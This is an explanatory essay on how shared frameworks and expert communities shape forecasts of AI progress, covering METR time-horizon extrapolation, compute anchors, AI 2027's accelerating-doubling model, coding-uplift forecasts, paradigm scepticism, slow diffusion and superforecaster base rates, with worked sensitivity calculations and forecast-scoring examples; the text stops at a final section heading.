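# How shared frameworks and expert communities shape forecasts of AI progress

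## Forecasts, frameworks and the communities that share them

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability, or of how likely they are to reach it by a certain date. People in the field call these forecasts timelines. The milestone is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though forecasters define it differently. AI researchers, professional forecasters, company leaders and economists all publish timelines. Nearly all of them take definitions, measurements and assumptions about cause and effect from the people around them, and these can matter as much as the evidence.

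In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about sixteen hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" METR's graph, because it could do nearly everything METR had to test it with and the graph no longer showed the limit of its abilities. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported Wildeford's worry but saw no need to panic, at least not yet.

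Marcus accepted the number for the sake of argument but objected that 50% is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. He also thought that much of the recent gain probably came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, which work best where a machine can check the answer. He doubted that the doubling would continue, comparing it to a baby that doubles its weight in four months but does not keep doing so until college.

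The two men were divided by their frameworks, the shared sets of concepts, indicators and causal assumptions that people use to turn evidence into forecasts. The concept in dispute was capability, which could mean finishing a long task sometimes or finishing it reliably. The indicator was the 50% horizon, and the causal assumption was that whatever drove the past doublings would drive the next ones. Frameworks can overlap. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) made two of Marcus's objections and still called the progress really impressive.

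### Where a framework enters a forecast

A framework first shapes a forecast through the wording of the question. A survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same survey gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, when every occupation could be fully automated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose text was drafted by language models under human review, presents the two figures together. They are 69 years apart, yet either could be taken as the answer to "when will AI do everything we do?"

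The choice of evidence is the next point of entry, and a single benchmark already offers several versions of it. METR times skilled people on each of its software tasks, 228 of them in the data that *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses. It then estimates how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, with a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the model's 50% horizon and β the steepness of the fall. When t equals h, p is one half. For Mythos, h is about sixteen hours. At an 80% success rate the horizon drops to about four hours, the figure that Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives. Those two points fit a β of 1, and if the same curve held further out, the horizon at 95% would be roughly 50 minutes. That last number is arithmetic and not a measurement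 (Marcus complains that nobody has the data), but it shows how far the choice of success rate moves the picture.

Naam would rather not use the benchmark. In November 2026, he relied instead on records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. He estimated that models reach 80% success there on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer. METR has also moved some way towards messier evidence. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. One was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

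Finally, a forecaster has to turn the evidence into a date or a probability. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the 50% horizon for the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because the recent pace might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra (2026) then guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

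Her arithmetic assumes exponential growth. METR had found that a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon, plotted against release date, fitted the frontier models very well, and a straight line in logarithms is an exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's figures for 15 frontier models and fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

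h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and γ is the ceiling. Their curve had its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The results differ partly because the two teams measured error differently. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold miss counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, so the newest and longest horizons dominate the fit.

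A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so an inflection point in mid-2025 implies a ceiling of a few hours. Opus 4.6 and Mythos have since exceeded that ceiling, so this fit set it too low. Ge and colleagues also argue more generally that the data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth, and this still seems right. They call continued exponential growth plausible.

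### Epistemic communities

None of these people invented the time horizon for their own use, or the habit of extending its trend. The political scientist Peter Haas studied how expert groups come to share ideas of this kind, and how governments take them up, in cases that included nuclear arms control, whaling and the ozone layer. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expertise and international policy, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members have four things in common:

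- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their domain, and so about which policies would help;
- tests of validity, meaning criteria of their own for weighing and accepting knowledge;
- a policy enterprise, a set of problems to which they direct their skills in the belief that people will be better off for it.

Haas separated such communities from other groups by asking which beliefs the members share.

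| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared values** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared values** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

Under this scheme, economists as a whole are a profession, because they share methods and a body of knowledge but no programme. Keynesians do share a programme, so they can form an epistemic community within the profession. In the whaling case, the cetologists were the epistemic community, while the industry's managers and the environmental lobby were interest groups.

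Haas also proposed that if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. Real communities may not always meet this demanding standard because, as Haas notes, the ties among members offer moral support for unpopular beliefs and make it harder for anyone to recant later. The same group could withdraw at one time and resist recanting at another, and which response prevails in a forecasting community is an empirical question.

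Later scholars mostly applied the concept to groups of scientists. Cross (2013) criticised this narrowing in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*. Haas had explicitly allowed members from any profession with a strong enough claim to knowledge that society values. His broader definition matters for AI because some influential forecasters have never trained a model.

### Who forecasts AI

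The largest body of opinion comes from AI researchers who answer surveys, chiefly those of AI Impacts, a project that polls people who have published at machine-learning conferences. These researchers know the technology first-hand, but few of them forecast for a living. In Haas's terms, they look more like a discipline than an epistemic community.

Superforecasters are generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments, most of which concerned politics and economics. The case for listening to them about AI rests on that record, not on knowledge of the field. Their main shared standard is that a forecast is good if it scores well.

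Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave risk. They and AI safety researchers form a network that produces many of the detailed AI timelines. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton describe an "AI safety epistemic community" whose members work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. They name four things that sustain it: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

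Leaders of AI companies see unreleased models and internal data that outsiders do not. Some of them expect AGI within one to four years, as Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026. Their forecasts also help them raise money and recruit staff.

Economists tend to approach AI progress through investment, adoption and output. They ask what a capability costs and how long firms take to reorganise around it, so they treat a finding about software tasks as only the start of a forecast.

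Sceptics of rapid change are a looser group, who mostly share a conclusion rather than a single framework. Marcus doubts that current methods lead to general intelligence, whereas Naam calls AI's real-world abilities impressive but disputes the charts that extrapolate from benchmarks.

Journalists report these forecasts to the wider public and choose which number goes in the headline. The journalist Derek Thompson has suggested that when a measure becomes a meme, it grows more popular but less precise. The Newsroom America article on METR's new tasks summarizes an MIT Technology Review article about METR's post, so its readers are three steps from the data.

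The groups overlap, and one finding can pass through most of them in a few days. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November 2026. Anthropic insisted on redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported the main result: since October 2025 Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a regular participant in AI safety debates, responded at once with *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which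 AI systems build their own successors without human help, perhaps less than a year away. Naam pointed to the view of the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration.

Forecasts still vary within a community. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

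### How to read and score a forecast

A careful forecast of a date is a probability distribution that assigns some probability to each possible year and some to "never". Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 30% by 2032 and 50% by 2040, with 15% for not at all this century. Her median forecast is 2040, the year by which she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Another forecaster with the same median might give only a 1% chance by 2028, which is a large difference for a government deciding what to do this year. Researchers can calculate a survey's median forecast by taking the median of the respondents' medians, or by averaging all their distributions and finding the year when the average crosses 50%. The two methods can give different years.

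Forecasters can also give distributions for quantities. Cotra's January forecast had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40, so she saw a one-in-five chance of a result above roughly 40.

To check a forecast, someone has to resolve the question by applying a rule fixed in advance and declaring what happened. "Will AI be transformative by 2030?" has no such rule, but "Will METR publish a 50% time horizon above 24 hours for any model by 31 December 2026?" has a source, a threshold and a deadline. Even so, the horizon may become impossible to measure. Cotra suspected that her colleagues might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure horizons through the end of the year. If nobody can measure the horizon, a "no" on this question would be weak evidence about what the models can do.

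Two scores are common for yes-or-no questions. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A lower score is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and a score closer to zero is better. On the METR question, three hypothetical forecasters would score as follows.

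| Probability of "yes" | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Logarithmic if yes | Logarithmic if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 |

The scores differ most in how they treat overconfidence. A forecaster who says 99% and sees the event fail gets a Brier score of 0.98, not far from the worst possible score of 1. Her logarithmic score is −4.61, and at 100% it would have been minus infinity. (Some authors add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every Brier score, so figures from two studies may not be comparable as they stand.)

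Under both scores, a forecaster can expect to do best by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is p but states q, her expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p. An evaluator can score a distribution over dates by splitting it into yes-or-no questions, one for each deadline. A single question is weak evidence of skill because luck can decide the result, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

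### What a shared framework can do to a forecast

Sharing a framework helps forecasters pool knowledge, because one organisation can build the tasks and time the humans, and everyone else can start from the result. It also makes assumptions easier for others to examine. Cotra could tell within weeks that her forecast was too low because she had stated it on a public scale. Ge and colleagues could fit a rival curve to METR's data because METR had released the data. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the arrival of an AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers. The update lists the reasons, including new METR measurements, so a critic can dispute them one at a time, which isn't possible with a forecast based on private intuition.

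The same arrangement can lead many people to make the same mistake. METR's horizons were the main input to the original AI Futures Project model, and Naam notes that other well-known charts rest on the same concept and data. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark's design is inadequate for the role it has acquired. If he is right, the flaw affects every forecast that depends on it. Sarma and colleagues say the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates, which is true to the extent that the methods are independent.

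Experts' opinions can also shift together without a matching change in measured AI progress. Wiblin recalls preparing a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened during 2025, but opinion reversed before he could publish it. By his account, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, had risen at the same fast pace since September 2024. One explanation is herding. Another is that coding agents became useful to a great many programmers in the same few weeks, and people changed their minds together because they had all seen this happen.

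Averaging forecasts doesn't reduce an error that all the forecasters share. Both Wiblin and Naam mention that an engineer who already knows the code might finish METR's tasks in as little as a tenth of the time METR records. Suppose that ten forecasters all derive their dates from METR's horizons, and that these horizons are ten times longer than what AI can manage in a real workplace. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, each forecaster's date is about 13 months too early, and so is their average. If horizons double every seven months, the error is nearly two years. Naam also finds that the workplace horizon is growing more slowly than the benchmark one. If he is right, the error grows the further ahead the group forecasts.

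## Identifying the framework behind a forecast

Forecasters who lean on the same measurement share its faults, so anyone weighing their forecasts needs to know what each one rests on. Forecasters rarely set this out in full. An analyst can usually reconstruct it by writing the forecast as a chain of five links:

- the target, which is the event the forecaster wants to date;
- the indicator, which she measures to see how close the target is;
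- the trend or causal model that carries the indicator forward;
- the adjustment she makes for whatever the model leaves out;
- the date or probability at the end.

The analyst then changes each link in turn, keeping the others fixed, and notes how far the answer moves. The replacement values should be ones that some informed person actually holds, since an absurd input will move any forecast a long way. The link that moves the answer most is usually where the framework most influences the forecast.

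The blogger Scott Alexander's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is a good one to practise on. He gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His main indicator is METR's time horizon, whose exponential trend would reach human level near the early end of that range. He adjusts for other people's views, mostly deferring to the AI Futures Project, where he sides with Eli Lifland's later dates over Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier ones. He also leaves some room for the view that AI is a normal technology, because intelligent people hold it. Analysts would be wrong to count his forecast as another independent reading of METR's graph, because his median would probably move if Lifland changed his mind.

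Sometimes one observation changes two links. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt explains that when AI systems turn out to be more useful than he thought, he concludes that the field is further along and also that it will move faster, because useful systems speed up AI research. Changing each link separately would understate how much the observation matters to him.

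### Compute models

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said this would mean the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. In the draft, she asked readers not to circulate the key graphs widely because the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's view.

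Her indicator was compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. She asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when a project could afford it. To answer the first question, she used the human brain as a proof that general intelligence is possible, and made six estimates of the compute that went into "training" it. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives these central values and weights.

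| Anchor | What it counts | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same network with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
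| Long-horizon network | The same network with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% of the probability covered the possibility that every anchor was much too low. The horizon in these anchors is the amount of experience needed to determine whether a change to a system improved it. It differs from METR's time horizon, though both came from the idea that long tasks are harder.

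To estimate when training would become affordable, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the largest country's GDP. The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

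A simplified version is enough to test the links. If the growth rate is steady, then

years = log₁₀(compute needed / compute available) / log₁₀(growth per year)

GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the medium-horizon anchor was 11.5 powers of ten higher. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander reports that Cotra's assumptions amounted to growth of 3.6 times a year in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. At that rate, the gap closes in 2041. (The full model had a later median, partly because of the heavier anchors and the slower growth after 2025.) For the actual growth rate, Alexander cites a 2025 review by John Crox, which used Epoch's data and found growth of 10.7 times a year. At that rate, the gap closes in 2031.

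Most of the difference comes from algorithms. Cotra assumed they improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch estimates 200%. Changing that number alone moves the forecast from 2041 to about 2033. Correcting only the growth of hardware and spending moves it to 2037. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was a paper on image classifiers, where the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers find it easier to optimise for a narrow benchmark than for general ability. Alexander thinks image classifiers instead understate progress, because researchers had already made the simple improvements on that easy task but had many left to make at the frontier.

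Alexander also says that the much-mocked anchors hardly matter because the high and low ones cancel out. This is true of the weighted average, but a forecaster who trusted only one anchor would get 2029 from the lifetime anchor or 2052 from the evolution anchor, using the same simple calculation and Cotra's growth rate. The lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave only 5% weight, looks wrong, because effective compute has already passed it (six years at 10.7 times a year brings 10²³ to roughly 10²⁹) and the economy isn't doubling every two and a half years.

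Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her 2020 forecast had given 15% by 2036. The first reason she lists for the revision is a change in the target. She had pictured a system able to do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. This less demanding target also shortened the training horizon she thought necessary. A factual correction had a modest effect by comparison. Hardware in 2020 had offered nearly ten times more computation per dollar than she had assumed, but at her growth rate a factor of ten shifts the forecast by a little under two years.

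Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in 2023. In his model, AI systems take over a growing share of AI research tasks, which speeds up hardware and software progress and so produces better systems. The median moved from 2053 to 2043, and Crox got about 2030 when he put Epoch's numbers into the model. Davidson was mainly interested in how fast AI progresses once the loop starts. As Sarma and colleagues describe his results, the time between AI that slightly speeds up research and AI that can replace the researchers could be a few years under a wide range of assumptions. That estimate depends mostly on guesses about the rate and ceiling of automation.

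Compute models would be hard to defend if more effective compute stopped producing more capable systems, or if it went well past the higher anchors without producing transformative AI. So far, the scaling trend has mostly held, and effective compute hasn't yet reached the neural network anchors.

### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

When Thomas Kwa and his colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, they gave forecasters a much simpler chain. The target is often a month of human work, or 167 hours, and the model is a steady doubling:

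date = start + doubling time × log₂(target / current)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and reaching 167 hours would take 3.8 doublings. METR's figures from January 2026 include two doubling times, 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Several later estimates are about four months, which is the doubling time used in the starting case here.

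| Link changed | Value | Months from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours, doubling every 4 months, 167-hour target | 15 |
| Doubling time | 89 days | 11 |
| Doubling time | 196 days | 24 |
| Current horizon | 5.3 hours, the low end of METR's 95% interval | 20 |
| Current horizon | 66 hours, the high end | 5 |
| Target | A work year of 2,000 hours | 30 |

Uncertainty about the current horizon matters just as much as uncertainty about the doubling time, which people argue about most. The interval for the current horizon is wide because the test had few tasks left that were hard enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra notes that the suite had 19 tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The human completion times for long tasks were also more often estimated than measured.

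The success rate is another part of the target. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours" for 50% success and at 3 hours 6 minutes for 80%, somewhat below the four hours that Naam cites. If both horizons double every four months, the 50% horizon reaches a work month in about 13.5 months and the 80% horizon in about 23, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the forecast date by nearly ten months. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so this calculation is a sensitivity test, not a prediction of dates.

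After the release of GPT-5, Greenblatt calculated in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that, with a 170-day doubling time, AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in four years. He thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially at that point. In early 2026 a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's first-quarter update repeated the calculation with a newer doubling time of 125 days and got February 2029, only about six months sooner. Yet Greenblatt had brought his median for full automation forward by two years. When the reader asked what explained the rest, Greenblatt answered that he now expected faster progress, more acceleration from AI itself, and an earlier point at which the trend would bend upwards. So most of his revision came from changes to his causal model, which a reader looking only at METR's graph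 would have missed.

Cotra worries instead that the indicator may stop meaning much. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a team can divide a month-long project and nearly always divides a year-long one. If AI systems could reliably handle 80-hour pieces of work, some systems might manage others and keep projects of almost any size going. Her colleague Tom has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. If that is the right measure, the horizon in solo hours should soon rise faster than any steady doubling. Cotra doubts that the division of labour will fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

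This framework would look weaker if several new frontier models in a row fell below the trend on tasks long enough to measure them, or if the horizon kept doubling while AI became no more useful at work. Naam's comparison with workplace records is an attempt to show something close to the second.

### AI that automates AI research

Another group of forecasters expects the trend to speed up as AI does more of the research that drives it. The best-known account is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander, Lifland and two colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a company reaches the first milestone, a superhuman coder, then automates the rest of AI research and reaches superintelligence soon after.

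One of the timeline models behind the scenario extended METR's trend, and in many of its simulated runs each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, then

months for n doublings = D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

With D at four months, shrinking doubling times only slightly reduce the time needed for the 3.8 doublings from 12 hours to a work month, from 15 months to 13. But they also keep the total from ever exceeding 40 months, however many doublings are left. If the current horizon were 42 seconds, steady doubling would reach a work month in 55 months, and shrinking doubling times would reach it in 31. From a horizon of 41 thousandths of a second, the figures would be 95 and 37. With shrinking doubling times, a starting horizon about a thousand times shorter delays the forecast by only six months, so the date depends mainly on the shape of the curve.

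The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this the centre of a long critique in June 2025. titotal objected that the curve shot up to infinity within a few years almost regardless of the data, and that the forecasters had given little reason for choosing it. titotal also found errors in the modelling. Lifland accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but defended the curve's general shape. He argued that a system that can do any task a human can, however long, has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, so the trend must bend upwards before such a system exists. This seems a fair argument that the curve bends eventually, but it does not show that the bend has started or that 10% is the right amount, and the forecast date depends on both.

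The same group has since conceded two "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The first is that nobody knows what horizon the milestone corresponds to, or whether it corresponds to any finite horizon. The second is that people disagree so strongly about how the trend will bend that their predictions differ vastly. The milestone is now the Automated Coder from the group's first-quarter update, an AI worth more to a company than all its human software engineers.

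The method the group now prefers starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the quantity they extrapolate is uplift minus one. In the simple version,

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Those values give 21 months, or about May 2028 if the clock starts in August 2026. Here is the same sum with other values from the update:

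| Link changed | Value | Months |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Uplift now | 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| Uplift now | 1.04, from a METR study that METR thinks ran low | 44 |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 15 |
| Uplift at the milestone | 32, the full model's median | 25 |

The forecast date is most sensitive to how much AI systems speed up people's work today, and people who use these systems every day still disagree about that. Kokotajlo's reading of the Anthropic surveys suggested a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, but he settled on five, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose subjective sense was that the doubling was slower. On this arithmetic, the longer doubling time adds about six months to his forecast.

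Besides uplift, the full model uses the time horizon and the leading AI company's revenue to estimate when the milestone will arrive. It also accounts for the extra speed that automated research brings. The forecasters then adjust the output by hand. With Brendan Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The published forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which rules out delay by governments. This assumption is part of what is being forecast, so a reader who overlooks it will think the forecasters expect the milestone sooner than they do.

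In early 2026, Lifland's median for full coding automation was in the early 2030s, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, while his co-author Kokotajlo's median was still 2029.

The framework would be less credible if uplift levelled off well below 20, or if companies automated their coding but research went no faster because experiments, data or judgement held it back. Halstead mentions a version of this, in which the uplift trend could slow even as the systems get cleverer if trustworthiness improves more slowly than technical skill.

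### The view that AI needs a new paradigm

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks all of these trends are heading in the wrong direction. According to Sarma and colleagues, he argues that models that generate text piece by piece cannot reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no ability to plan. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, would learn abstract representations of the world by observing it, without predicting the next word. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and perhaps much longer.

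LeCun's forecast has no numerical indicator. He looks at whether certain abilities are present, and his causal claim is that scale will not produce them. Changing METR's doubling time from four months to seven would not change his forecast, so he can accept every measurement METR has published and remain unimpressed. Very little of the forecast would remain without the causal claim.

LeCun's view that AI needs a new paradigm doesn't imply a late date. A decade from October 2024 is 2034, the same year as Alexander's median and well before the median in Cotra's 2020 report. Someone who compared only the dates would think that LeCun and Alexander broadly agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, even used the prospect of a new paradigm to argue for shorter timelines than Cotra's. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably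 find better ones first. You can infer little about when someone will have a new idea from the belief that one is necessary, and there is no good data series for that, so forecasters using this framework choose a date mostly by judgement.

A system built on language models that planned well in unfamiliar settings, and understood cause and effect there, would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. But it is hard to agree on what counts as "built on language models". Since 2024 developers have had models reason at length before they answer, and time horizons have grown faster since then. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a speed-up within the old paradigm. Marcus, who credits symbolic tools with much of the recent gain, could call it a partial departure. Unless sceptics say in advance which components would count as a new paradigm, they can attribute almost any success to one.

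### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a different kind of scepticism in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They focus less on when a capable system will exist than on how long the economy will take to use it. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often treat as one: when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workflows, and when it measurably changes productivity or jobs. After American factories began to adopt electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across manufacturing. AI could face similar delays from regulation, the cost of reorganising firms, the slow pace of building robots and factories, and opposition from workers and voters. People who hold this view tend to place the economic transformation in the 2040s or later.

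The forecast here is the date AI gains the capability plus the lag before it is put to use, and the lag affects the result more. Alexander forecasts the two separately. His median date for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, and his median lag before AI actually does half of them is ten years, which gives about 2044. (Medians don't strictly add up, but the sum is good enough here.) A lag as long as electrification's would give a date between 2054 and 2074. A three-year lag would give 2037, and he thinks there is a 25% chance that the real lag will be shorter than that. None of the disputed doubling times for METR's trend would shift the date nearly as much.

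Alexander bases his ten-year estimate on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread through the jobs where it was invaluable, and on his impression that AI is spreading faster. He also points out that a capable enough AI could install itself and train the staff, which no earlier technology could do. Sarma and colleagues add that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launching. This impressive figure measures deployment, as a count of factories with electric light would have in 1900.

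Broad productivity gains within a few years of a new capability would be evidence against slow diffusion, but better benchmark scores are not, because people who expect slow diffusion can also expect capable systems soon. The slow-diffusion argument is also weaker against the AI Futures Project's milestone than against Alexander's, because an Automated Coder would work inside the company that built it, where much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe doesn't arise.

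### Base rates

Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, existential risk and other fields. They forecast algorithmic progress and spending on AI, and some of them later said how likely they thought transformative AI was. The term was defined as a year in which world output grew by more than 15%. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, then put their forecasts into the Direct Approach, a model from Epoch that resembles Cotra's but uses scaling laws instead of brains to estimate the compute needed.

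| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median year from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070 from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070 in the group's own view | – | 3.75% | 16% |

(The spending ranges are not quite comparable, because Epoch's are 80% intervals and the others 90%.)

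The model is the same in every column, so the 29-year difference between 2036 and 2065 comes entirely from the inputs, and growth in spending was the largest single cause. In the last two rows, the model gives a 53% chance by 2070 with the superforecasters' own inputs, but the superforecasters themselves gave 3.75%. No reasonable change to the inputs would close that gap, so they evidently either did not believe that enough compute leads to explosive growth or gave the whole model very little weight.

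The forecasters' written reasons show that they started from the historical record and wanted a strong reason to depart from it. One team discussed a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of image classifiers and remarked that "such levels usually revert to the mean". Another observed that the cost of the largest training runs seemed to have stayed near $10 million for several years.

The trouble is that the record doesn't fix a single number. A simple formula from Laplace says that if an event has failed to happen in n years, the chance that it happens in the next m years is

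m / (n + m + 1)

Someone who counts 200 years of modern economic growth without a 15% year gets a 19% chance of one in the 48 years from 2022 to 2070. Counting the 66 years since AI research began in earnest gives 42%, and reaching 3.75% would require counting about 1,230 years. Nothing suggests that the superforecasters used this formula, but it shows why it is useful to check what a forecaster counts as a similar case in any forecast from base rates. That choice largely determines the result, much as the choice of curve did in *AI 2027*.

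A base rate stops being reliable when the process behind it changes. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by about 10% a year, and it has grown many times faster. This is strong evidence against their spending assumption but weaker evidence against the 3.75% figure, which didn't depend on that assumption.

### When the model comes after the number

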